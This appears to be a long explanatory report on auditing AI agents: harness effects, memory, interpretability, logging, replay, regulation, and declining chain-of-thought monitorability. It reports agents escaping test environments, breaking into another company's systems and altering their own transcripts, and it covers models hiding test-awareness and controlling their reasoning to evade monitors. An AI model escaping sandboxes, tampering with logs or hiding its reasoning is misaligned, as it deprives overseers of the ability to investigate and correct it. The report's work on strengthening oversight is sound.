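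Estimating an interaction takes more runs than a simple comparison because it combines the errors in four measurements. If each percentage in the invented table came from 25 independent attempts, the 95% margin of error on the 25-point interaction would be about 33 points either way, so the auditor couldn't tell whether there was an interaction. With 100 attempts each, the margin would be about 17 points, and with 400 it would be about 8.

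### How much the harness contributes

Wang, Zhao and Ding ran five open-weight models with each of five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, or 8,025 runs in total. The tasks included calculating risk scores, finding facts in long patient histories, and resolving insurance denials in a web browser. On average, differences between models accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, and differences between harnesses for 12%. Another 12% came from particular models suiting particular harnesses, and the remaining 18% from differences between repeated runs.

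These shares depend on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. When agents had to find facts in patient histories, changing the model affected scores more than changing the harness when all five models were included, but less when only the three models that Wang, Zhao and Ding focus on were included.

In the calculation and patient-history tasks, the harness contributed mostly by helping the agent give an answer at all, rather than by reasoning. For a given model, changing the harness could change how often the agent gave any answer by up to 54 percentage points. With one model, a harness called ZeroClaw ran out of time in 50 of 96 runs of the calculation tasks. But on questions that a model answered with every harness, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

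The auditor needs the log as well as the success rates to learn where a step took place. If the shop's agent ran a test, the log shows that a separate program computed the result, whether or not the result helped. Some steps are harder to assign to one part. Wang, Zhao and Ding built a simple harness in which they could switch off one mechanism at a time. The harness controlled when to summarise the history, but the model wrote the summaries. With summarising switched off, one model's score on the browser tasks fell from 0.44 to 0.05, because the history outgrew the input limit in 67 of 72 runs.

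A harness's contribution can also change completely with the model and the task. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four harnesses on six sets of tasks, with three or four models on each set and four attempts per task. The table shows average success rates for two of the models with two of the harnesses, Codex and OpenCode.

| Task | Model | With Codex | With OpenCode |
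|---|---|---|---|
| 45 software bugs | DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.1% | 32.2% |
| 45 software bugs | MiniMax M3 | 30.6% | 62.8% |
| 75 long-context tasks | DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 50.7% | 31.0% |
| 75 long-context tasks | MiniMax M3 | 87.0% | 21.0% |

On software bugs, replacing Codex with OpenCode doubled MiniMax's success rate and slightly lowered DeepSeek's, so which model did better depended on the harness. On long-context tasks, both models did much better with Codex. An auditor who tested MiniMax only on bugs would conclude that OpenCode was much better than Codex, which is false for long-context tasks.

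Showing that the harness affects an agent's score doesn't explain why. On a set of multi-day office tasks, the model Kimi K2.7 scored about 12 out of 100 with Codex and with a harness called Pi, but 70 with OpenCode. Zhang and colleagues looked for moments when Kimi's reasoning included a plan to act but the model then produced neither an action nor any visible text. This happened in 40.5% of runs with Pi, 6.75% with Codex and none with OpenCode. With both Pi and Codex, the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so something else must have caused most of the gap between harnesses.

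*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) gives one reason a harness suits some models better than others. Models start almost all repairs of their own errors, so success often depends on whether the harness reports a failure in a form the model can use.

### Exchanging models and memories

Goyal and Ray had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, write notes on the same fictional histories. Each model then answered questions using its own notes and the other model's notes.

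| Model answering | With Llama's notes | With Qwen's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Qwen | 33.9% | 47.2% |

Changing the writer changed accuracy by 10 to 13 points, while changing the reader changed it by less than 4. Yet Qwen was the better reader when both models had the full history, with 91% accuracy to Llama's 71%. It probably lost this advantage because no reader can recover a fact that the notes leave out.

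To find where accuracy was lost, Goyal and Ray gave the reader the right note directly, and then the original event. They attribute about 80% of the lost accuracy to writing the notes and only 6% to finding the right one. When the store held excerpts from the original history instead of notes, 81% of the loss came from failed searches. Goyal and Ray caution that these tests don't give a complete causal account. They tested only two small models, on histories short enough to fit in the context window.

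A model sometimes does better with another model's notes than with its own, as Llama did with Qwen's. The coding agents in *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) also gained from other models' memories, but they gained most from their own. An auditor therefore can't assume that a new model will use a memory store in the same way as the model that wrote it.

A model can also pick up habits from a memory that another model left behind. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) changed an agent's model partway through a series of linked tasks, such as buying products within a shared budget. The new model received the full record of the earlier sessions, including the old model's reasoning. When Qwen3.5-4B took over the shopping tasks from the larger Qwen3.5-27B, its success rate on the remaining tasks was about 35 points higher than when it handled every session itself.

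Some of this gain could have come from the larger model's better purchases, so Choi and colleagues also compared only runs whose earlier sessions had the same successes and failures. The effects were smaller, but weaker models still generally did better with stronger models' records, and stronger models did worse with weaker models' records.

The new model's behaviour changed as well. In one example, the smaller model used short search queries with its own record and more detailed ones with the larger model's record. Choi and colleagues measure such changes with a ratio:

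shift = (new model with inherited record − new model with own record) / (old model with own record − new model with own record)

In an invented example, the small model normally uses 4 words per search and the large one uses 10. If the small model uses 8 after inheriting the large model's record, the shift is (8 − 4) / (10 − 4), or about 0.67. A shift of 0 means the new model behaved as it normally does, and a shift of 1 means it matched the old model.

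The reasoning behind a success may therefore have happened in an earlier session, in a different model. When Choi and colleagues removed the reasoning from the inherited record but kept the actions and results, the small model's average score across three kinds of task fell from 28.6 to 12.5. The deleted reasoning contained intermediate results and checks as well as examples of how to approach a task, so they can't say how much of the drop came from losing the examples.

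### Looking inside the model

Changing a note and rerunning the agent can show that the note affected a decision, but not what happened inside the model, such as whether the model was already inclined to skip the tax module before it read the note. Researchers with access to the model's activations can investigate this more directly.

An auditor can train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, to estimate whether the model treats the tax module as checked. If the estimate jumps when the model reads the note, the note is the likely source. But the model may not use the information that the probe finds in its activations.

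*Activation patching*, one of the causal interventions that van Duijn and colleagues cover, tests whether the model uses information in its activations. The auditor runs the model once with a note saying the tax module has been checked, and once with a note saying it hasn't. She then repeats the first run, but replaces the activations at one layer and one position in the text with those from the second run. If the model now decides to inspect the tax module, the copied activations carried information that affects the decision. By trying other layers and positions, she can trace how the information travels through the model.

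Patching has some of the same problems as removing notes or tools. If two routes inside the model carry the same information, changing one may have no effect. Mixing activations from two runs can also put the model in a state it would never reach by itself.

Other methods can reveal steps that nobody thought to look for. The Jacobian lens, for example, reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that, in their tests, was better at revealing the intermediate results a model used in its reasoning. They present the work as an early result. If an intermediate result appears in the lens's output but not in the model's written text, that is evidence that the model computed it internally.

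*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for putting activations into words by training two copies of a model together. One copy describes an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a good description has to preserve much of the information in the activation.

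Anthropic used this method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The translations revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with other methods. Such checks are sensible because the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a description could in principle help the second copy reconstruct an activation and still mislead a human reader.

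In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that translating activations into text is proving feasible, and that Anthropic already uses such tools as a basis for monitoring. But his team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. He also writes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on finding out which parts of the context drove a model's decision.

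An auditor could use a translation of the agent's activations to identify a possible source of the reasoning, then test it by removing that source. If the translation mentions yesterday's notes just before the shop's agent skips the tax module, she could delete the line about the module from the notes, along with any copies elsewhere, and rerun the job enough times to see whether the agent still skips the module.

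## What should an audit cover and record?

To test whether a line in NOTES.md made the web shop's agent skip the tax module, an auditor needs a saved copy of the file as it was when the agent read it. What else she needs depends on whether she is auditing the model alone, the model with a particular harness, or the agent as one customer uses it, including everything it has stored so far.

### The same weights in March and June

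Suppose the shop's owner hires an auditor in March. The auditor gives the agent 50 old bug reports. The agent runs every test, including the tax tests, before it finishes each report, so it passes.

In April a fault on the test server makes the tax tests hang, and the agent writes "tax tests hang, skip them" in NOTES.md. Somebody fixes the server the next day, but the line stays. In May the harness's developer releases an update that compacts the context earlier, and the summaries start to leave out the owner's typed request to run every test. On 9 June the agent, with the same weights it has had since March, changes a tax rate and finishes without running the tax tests.

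If the auditor retested the model alone in June, she would find nothing new. Testing it with the updated harness and an empty notes file probably wouldn't reveal the problem either, unless the jobs were long enough to trigger compaction. She would have to include the notes to see the failure reliably.

| What the auditor tests | What a pass supports | What voids it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Claims about how these weights respond to the kinds of prompt in the test | New weights, including a different model behind the same name |
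| The model with a stated harness | Claims about how the two together handle similar tasks from a known starting point | New weights, or a change to the prompts, tools, permissions or compaction |
| A deployment with its memory | Claims about how this customer's agent behaves at present | Any of the above, or a change to the notes, skill files or data it relies on |

Some software has to send a model its prompts, so even a test of the model alone involves a very simple harness. A careful report would describe that harness too.

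A deployment can also pass when its model would fail. If the model often tries to delete files and the harness blocks the command every time, the deployment is safe in that respect, but the same model may delete files under another harness.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that every finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Taken literally, this would void the audit of the web shop's deployment every evening, when the agent updates its notes. The auditor could instead tie her finding to things that change less often, such as who can write to the notes and whether the owner must approve any entry that tells the agent to skip a check. Such an approval rule would have given the owner a chance to reject the April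 line. The auditor could also leave the owner a short set of tests to rerun as the notes change.

### Reconstructing one decision

In late June a customer complains about the tax on an order, and the auditor wants to know why the agent didn't run the tax tests on the 9th. She needs seven things:

- The model version. The name the harness requested may not be enough, because a provider can change the model behind a name. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) presents an auditing tool, TRACE, that records both the name requested and the name the provider reports.
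- The full context of each call to the model, including the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and any summary of earlier work. TRACE saves the context before each call, so a researcher doesn't have to guess from the output what the agent had read.
- The model's written reasoning, if the provider releases it.
- Every tool call, with its inputs and results.
- The contents of the memory at that moment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against recording only a pointer to the "current repository state", because the files will have changed by the time anyone reviews the decision.
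- The history of writes to the memory, showing who added or changed each line, when, and on what basis.
- The harness version and its settings.

She can use these records to trace the error back through the spring. The context for 9 June contains the line about skipping the tests. The history of writes shows the agent added it in April, and the tool results from that session show the tests hanging. The harness version explains why the owner's request was missing from the summary.

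Without the history of writes, she would know what the notes contained but not where the line came from. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found little research on this kind of audit, most of it shallow. It concludes that if the software never stored the origin of each entry, an auditor can only guess which entry caused an action.

Existing logs often leave out important details. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. The paper therefore proposes measuring both the share of important actions that appear in the record and whether each entry has enough detail to reconstruct the action.

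An entry for each tool call is a reasonable compromise between too little detail and too much. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, one entry covering a plan, three tool calls, an edit and a check is too coarse to show which step went wrong, while an entry for every token makes the decisions hard to find among thousands of events. A sample entry for a call in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) records the identity of the session, the plan the agent was following, the model, and the version of the policy that allowed the call. An investigator could use such entries to find every call that relied on a particular permission after the plan changed.

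### Recording reasons

A snapshot of the files on the evening of 9 June would show that the agent hadn't run the tax tests, but not whether it had followed the note, forgotten the tests or decided they were irrelevant. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can reliably work out an agent's reasons from saved states alone, so developers have to record them separately.

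*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to log inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning, including rejected plans and "the influence of retrieved information on decisions". That influence is the hardest item to record. Software can log that a note was in the context, but measuring the note's influence takes an experiment, such as rerunning the job without the note.

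### Protecting the record from the agent

An agent that can edit its own logs could remove evidence. In July 2026, agents OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, mostly by reading about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR found the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts, and had managed to alter parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. The changes METR found were all small, but it couldn't rule out having missed more skilful ones.

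METR's general recommendation is to treat the systems that record and display what agents do as security-critical (Rein, 2026, *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*).

*NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, notes that without cryptographic protection a tampered log looks exactly like a genuine one. A common protection is to store a short fingerprint with each entry, computed from that entry and the previous fingerprint. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to recompute every later fingerprint, and a copy of the latest one kept elsewhere will reveal the change. This protects only what has already reached the log, so the recorder itself must also be out of the agent's reach. TRACE partly addresses this by hiding its logging software from the agent.

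### Replaying the decision

Once the auditor has the records, she can try to replay the decision by running the agent again from the same recorded inputs. She could connect the agent to real tools, or use what *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* calls mock replay, in which the agent has no access to live systems. A company can also use mock replay to see how a new model or prompt would have handled last month's cases.

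One replay isn't enough, because chance affects what the agent does. Suppose the agent skips the tax tests in 80 of 100 replays with the line in its notes, and in 5 of 100 without it. By the formula OpenAI uses for hints, the line accounts for at least 75 of the 80, or 94%. The line is therefore very likely a cause of the decision on 9 June, but replays can't make that certain, however many are run.

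The outside world may also have changed. A website that the agent read in June may have different text in July, and a test server may have new software. Recorded tool results solve this only while the replayed agent makes the same calls as the original. If it calls the tax tests this time, the log has no result to return, because the original agent never ran them. The auditor can still count that replay as one in which the agent didn't skip the tests. To find out what would have happened next, she needs a working copy of the shop's code and test server as they were on 9 June.

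A developer who has saved every byte still can't inspect Codex's encrypted reasoning or use it with another company's model. A plain-text summary of the reasoning is easier to read but may omit the step that mattered, and a model that continues from the summary doesn't have the same context.

Finally, the model may no longer be available. METR could not query the main model involved in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. It was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, but customers face a similar problem whenever a provider retires a model or changes it without notice. An auditor who expects to need replays should run them early or get the provider to agree to keep the model.

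### What full records cost

Storing every context separately is wasteful, because each request repeats almost everything in the one before. Suppose a session has 200 calls to the model, starting with 10,000 tokens of context and adding 1,000 with each later call. Saving all 200 contexts takes 21.9 million tokens. Saving the first context and then only the additions takes 209,000, about a hundredth as much, and loses nothing as long as the harness only adds text. If the harness compacts the context, the log must also store the new summary and mark where it replaced the history.

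Privacy is harder to deal with than storage. The shop's logs would contain customers' names, addresses and orders, along with private code and perhaps passwords that a tool printed by mistake. A second copy of this data gives thieves another target, and a customer who asks the shop to delete her data may not expect some of it to remain in an agent's old contexts. The shop could store fingerprints of sensitive files instead of the files themselves. A fingerprint can confirm that a file someone produces later is the one the agent read, but it can't be used to recreate the file if no copy remains.

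Restricting access is better when the auditor needs the actual text. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise material that the company can't share directly, but the auditor would then depend on another model to include the important details.

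The shop also has to decide how long to keep its logs. If it deletes them after six months, the log of the session in which the agent wrote the April line will be gone by November, but the line may still be in NOTES.md. It would be safer to keep the record of each write for at least as long as the entry is in use.

### Current guidance and law

*Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. By this definition, a deployment with poor logs is less monitorable than one with good logs, even if both use the same model. The primer also cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

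AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. An auditor can run more tests before deployment, but an incident investigator depends largely on the records somebody chose to keep. Taylor, who led the AISI report behind that page, counts logging and reproducibility among the neglected areas of oversight research. The report, which drew on interviews with 25 experts, recommends that developers keep logs detailed enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour, and that they keep agents' memories in text where possible. AISI has since found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

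Developers' reports on new models sometimes describe the harness behind a score, as Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview did for Humanity's Last Exam. This helps readers see what the score depended on. Repeating the test would also require the exact prompts and the harness's code.

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems, which combine a model with other parts such as a user interface. The logging duties apply to high-risk systems, a category that includes software for hiring and credit scoring but probably not a web shop's coding agent. Article 12 requires such systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 19 requires companies to keep the logs for at least six months, according to Tangible Security's *AI logging and monitoring best practices to fight cyber attacks*. The rules for general-purpose models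 began to apply in August 2025, ahead of those for high-risk systems, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026.

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents. LaRoche (2026) objects in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that these laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a developer must keep. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit of the largest developers. An auditor who arrives months after an incident may be unable to reconstruct it if the developer kept only a sparse log, even if the developer reported the incident on time.

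### Accountability when nobody can read the reasoning

The incidents of 2026 have also led lawyers to ask how responsibility would be affected if agents become harder to monitor. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) begins with the Hugging Face break-in and similar episodes involving agents from Anthropic and Google. O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not make AI more capable if that makes it harder for people to scrutinise.

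In the web shop example, responsibility for the undercharged tax depends on what caused it. The owner is responsible if it happened because she told the agent to skip the tests. The provider may be at fault if the model did not follow a clear instruction, the harness's developer if an update deleted the instruction, and an outsider if he planted the note. If the record doesn't show which of these happened, each of them can blame the others. Even with a good record of actions, an investigator may need the agent's reasoning to tell a mistake from deliberate sabotage.

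One could reply that the law can hold people responsible without knowing what an agent was thinking. A court could make the company that runs an agent pay for the harm the agent causes, much as employers often pay for their employees' mistakes. The company would then have a reason to choose agents it can control, and nobody would have to rely on written reasoning that may leave out the real cause. A rule requiring readable reasoning might even favour models that write convincing explanations.

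This reply is strong when the harm is small enough for someone to pay for, but weaker when no company could compensate for the harm and the aim is to stop the agent beforehand. Paying the shop's tax bill also doesn't show whether the fault was in one shop's notes or in a model that thousands of other companies use. But much of the evidence needed to settle this comes from tool calls, version numbers and the history of writes, which a company can record even if the model's reasoning is unreadable.

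### Auditing the model or the system

Some people want audits to focus on the model because harnesses can change daily. The same weights may serve thousands of customers, and no auditor could retest every customer's prompts, tools and notes after every change. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, acknowledge the main advantage of this approach, that it examines the source of a risk directly and any improvement reaches every deployment.

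Others want to audit the whole system because the behaviour arises there. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", such as drawing conclusions about the whole system from a test of one component in isolation. The comparisons of harnesses support this warning, since a single bug-repair score for MiniMax M3 would mislead customers who ran the model with a different harness.

Gomez and colleagues also dispute the idea that assurance about a model lasts longer than assurance about a system. They think it goes out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards and developers keep releasing new models, while logging, access controls and monitoring change more slowly. But the disagreement is partly about what "system" means, since a company can rewrite its prompts every week and keep the same logging system for years. Gomez and colleagues mean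 the controls around a model, whereas people who complain that harnesses change daily usually mean prompts, tools and settings.

The choice should therefore depend on the claim. To show that a model can't help someone build a weapon, an auditor has to test it with the strongest harness she can find, since with a weak one it may fail at something a customer later gets it to do. But she has to test the web shop's own deployment to support the claim that its agent always runs the tax tests. Gomez and colleagues favour combining audits of the model, the surrounding system and the company's governance, because one layer can reveal or make up for a failure in another, though they expect this to cost the most.

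A small business can't afford all that, but it can share the work with the model's provider and the harness's developer. The provider can test the model with several harnesses and publish their settings, and the developer can retest each update on long jobs as well as short ones. The shop's owner can then rerun a few of her 50 bug reports with the current NOTES.md whenever the model, the harness or an instruction in the notes changes.

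## Will agents keep their reasoning where it can be read?

The owner of the web shop can read NOTES.md, and an auditor can read the agent's tool calls and often its chain of thought, because developers build today's agents to reason and take notes in text. Language models don't have to work this way. A developer could get a model to do more of its work before it writes anything, or let the model save its notes as numbers that only it can use.

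### How work could move out of sight

The simplest change is for a model to do more of its reasoning in each forward pass. This can happen without any new design, because a better-trained model may immediately recognise a type of problem that an older one had to work through in writing.

A developer can also add steps to the pass with *recurrent depth*, which runs the input through some of the layers several times before the model produces a token. If an 80-layer model runs its middle 40 layers twice, each token gets 120 layers of processing, and the model writes nothing in between. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, quotes a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Astra uses this technique. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who replied that the depth of the company's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.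 A model with a fixed number of loops would still have to write during long calculations. Critics worry more about later models, because a developer who finds that looping helps has a reason to do more of it.

*Latent reasoning* removes the limit. Normally the last layer produces a vector, a long list of numbers, which the software uses to pick one token. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, that choice carries at most about 17 bits of information, whereas a vector of 10,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 160,000. In one form of latent reasoning, the software feeds the vector straight back into the first layer instead of picking a token, and can repeat this many times before the model writes its answer. Commentators call this kind of reasoning "neuralese". Korbak and colleagues' argument that long reasoning has to pass through the text fails if a result can get from the last layer to the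 first without becoming a word. After the report about Astra, Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that the day a leading developer trained a large model of this kind would be one of the darkest of the current era, and that it had not come.

Memory could become unreadable too. Many memory stores already search with vectors. The software turns each note into a vector and finds the notes closest to the query, but it gives the model the text of those notes. A *vector memory* would hold only vectors, which the software would insert directly into the model. The shop's owner would open the notes and find lists of numbers. She could still delete an entry and rerun a job to see what changed, but she couldn't spot a false entry by reading.

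An agent could do without notes if its developer trained the model a little further after each session. The weights would then store the fact that nobody had checked the tax module, but no file would record it, and the weights would no longer be the ones the auditor had tested. If the agent had learned something false, the developer might have to restore an earlier copy of the weights, because there would be no line in a file to delete.

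Taylor says that current systems store their memories and communicate with each other in text, and describes vector memory and continued weight updates as future possibilities. For the shop owner, the encrypted item that Codex keeps when it compacts a session is an early exception, although OpenAI's encryption is what stops her from reading it.

### Harder problems without written working

Researchers can already measure how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. AISI tests this with maths problems, which it rates by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of AISI's December report, says that without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested earlier managed problems of about 6 minutes.

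Both figures are estimates of difficulty, and Astra's may be too high. AISI, which assessed the model for OpenAI's September report on Astra, warned that it might have seen some of the problems in training and partly remembered the answers. AISI also had little time for testing. Other researchers can't easily repeat the test, because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra that answers without reasoning.

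The time a student needs is also a poor measure of how many steps the model took. A student may spend most of the 40 minutes on approaches that fail, and a model that recognises the right approach immediately can skip them. So the result doesn't show that Astra could plan 40 minutes of an agent's work without writing anything down. But it weakens the assumption that a model must write out any reasoning a person would find difficult. Auditors have relied on that assumption when they treat a clean chain of thought as evidence that there was no plan.

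Pachocki and others at OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* in November 2026. They studied how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect what a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains.

They found that models reason better without writing when their *base model*, the version produced by pretraining on large amounts of text, has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that came next. If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4.

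Developers have always tried to lower perplexity, because better prediction generally makes a model more useful. The finding therefore implies that ordinary progress reduces how much a model needs to write. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that lower perplexity correlates with better unwritten reasoning. The cause is uncertain, since developers often change a model's size, data and design together. But if the correlation continues, models will have less need to write out their reasoning, whichever change is responsible.

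Pachocki and colleagues also found that some architectural changes improve reasoning that models don't write out. They call both their measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and a model that can follow instructions about its reasoning may never use that ability to hide anything. They nevertheless conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

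### More control over the reasoning text

A model that can choose what to leave out of its reasoning can mislead a monitor. In March 2026 this risk looked minor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words relevant to the problem. At the web shop, a similar task would be to find the cause of the one-cent error without writing the word "rounding" while reasoning.

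OpenAI tested 13 models, which followed the instruction in between 0.1% and 15.4% of their chains of thought. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them they were being monitored raised the scores slightly.

Two other results were reassuring at the time. Models had less control when they reasoned for longer, and control also fell during reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results. In one small open model trained on maths, it fell more than tenfold. But larger models had somewhat more control, and OpenAI said it didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low.

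This rate rose within six months. OpenAI's report on Astra compares three of its models on chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions in 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. The March scores weren't limited to that length, so it is safer to compare these three models with each other than with the earlier 15.4%.

The effect of reinforcement learning seems to have changed as well. Korbak, who was investigating the cause at OpenAI, reported that Astra's control grew during this training, which hadn't happened with previous models. The November study also found that reinforcement learning can increase control, as can training on model-generated data. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, had found that reinforcement learning didn't materially reduce monitorability in the leading models of the time. That conclusion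 was reasonable for those models but proved a poor guide to the next ones.

AISI found that recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but struggled to keep this up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The models were explicitly instructed to leave the content out, and AISI gives no figures for how often models do this without being told. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports no sign that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. OpenAI infers from this that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

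*Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a model can benefit from writing without writing anything suspicious, just as someone plotting a revolution can keep train times in a notebook that the secret police will read. The thyroid experiment shows the same weakness, though the model wasn't plotting anything. It needed its written reasoning to reach a diagnosis and still didn't mention the patient's sex. Monitoring is more reliable when the part of the reasoning that would give the model away is itself too long to do without writing it down.

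### Can developers reverse the change?

OpenAI and some of its critics disagree about why Astra became harder to monitor. Korbak attributed the change to a jump in intelligence, not to the model's architecture or to any training that directly rewarded or penalised the text of its reasoning. Pachocki (2026) gives a slightly broader explanation in the essay *An Alien Mind*. He agrees that better pretraining lets models do more without words, and that they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. He adds that reasoning is now mixed with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself unsupervised.

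The commentary attributes much of the decline to greater ability but argues that it is too steep for ability alone to explain. Its author would have expected Astra, given its general ability, to manage problems of roughly five to nine minutes without writing. Some of the difference might come from recurrent depth, from accidental pressure on the reasoning text during training, which Anthropic has reported in its own models, or from pretraining data that now includes many discussions of how AI companies monitor reasoning.

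If one of these other causes matters, a developer could undo it and keep most of the model's ability. If ability alone is the cause, a developer can keep the old level of monitorability only by holding back the model or finding another way to monitor it. The November study supports parts of both accounts, because it found effects from pretraining and from some architectural changes. But it doesn't show how much each factor contributed to making Astra harder to monitor.

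The problem extends beyond OpenAI. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledges that its model Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions. AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, but it still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning.

### What AISI forecast in May

AISI had expected some of this. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examined five sources of evidence about AI systems: their behaviour, their chains of thought, their internal workings, their memory, and training that makes them more honest. They identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse, based on 25 expert interviews and a literature review.

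The report rates these problems by likelihood and severity. "Likely" means a 55% to 75% chance that a problem will reach the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. The top severity rating is for changes that would substantially compromise a source of evidence and leave no clear fallback. AISI based the ratings on judgement rather than counts of past cases, but later events can still provide evidence against the range it gave.

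The report's summary, which covers only the most severe and most likely problems, includes changes to memory and learning. Vector memory would make it harder to monitor an agent at work and to investigate it afterwards. Continual changes to an agent's weights would also undermine any audit done before deployment.

The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will replace reasoning in text. AISI says that if it did, one of the strongest sources of oversight would disappear. Both sides' arguments came up again in the dispute over Astra. If more computation per token makes models better or cheaper, a company that holds back may lose customers to one that doesn't. But one researcher quoted in the commentary doubted that Astra could be running the equivalent of 100 forward passes before each token, because such models are hard to train. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expects monitorability to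 limit how fast responsible developers can proceed, which would give them a commercial reason to preserve it.

By December AISI had tested more models, and Taylor and colleagues reported that some properties that make agents monitorable were weakening faster than AISI had expected. This supports the May forecast about written reasoning. We can't conclude from it whether the experts who expect latent reasoning to take over are right, because a model can need fewer words and still do all its long reasoning in writing.

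### What keeps work outside the model

There are also practical reasons for agents to keep using outside resources, but not all of them favour text.

The strongest reason for agents to keep using tools is that tools give exact results. A model that does more in each forward pass can still only predict how the web shop's tests will turn out, and running them usually takes less compute as well. Because tool calls go through the harness, an auditor could still see which tests the agent ran even if its reasoning became unreadable.

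With reasoning, however, developers save money when a model writes less, because every token of a chain of thought takes a forward pass. Astra already writes less than its predecessor, which leaves a monitor with less evidence. A smaller model that reasons for longer is more readable but uses more computing power.

Agents that work together need a common format, and text works for almost any combination of models and people. One model's vectors are generally useless to a model with different weights, so a company that uses several providers, or expects to change provider, has a good reason to keep its agents' notes in words. But copies of the same model could exchange vectors directly. Alex Mallen, another researcher quoted in the commentary, thinks groups of agents might do this because it is more efficient, and that companies would then lose a lot by going back to text.

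An agent on a long job has to store information outside its limited context window, but that information doesn't have to be readable. Vectors might even work better than text if they fit more information into the same space.

Agents will probably keep running tools and storing records outside their weights. It is less certain that people will be able to read those records and the agents' reasoning. Text has an advantage where different models or people have to share notes or reasoning. Elsewhere, it will survive mainly if developers decide that being able to read it is worth the extra resources.

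### Attempts to keep reasoning readable

The main safeguard so far has been to leave the chain of thought alone during training. If a developer penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating without writing about it. OpenAI has committed to not applying such pressure directly to the reasoning of its leading models. Taylor and his coauthors recommend that developers keep the most informative and fragile kinds of evidence out of training, and preserve text-based reasoning where possible.

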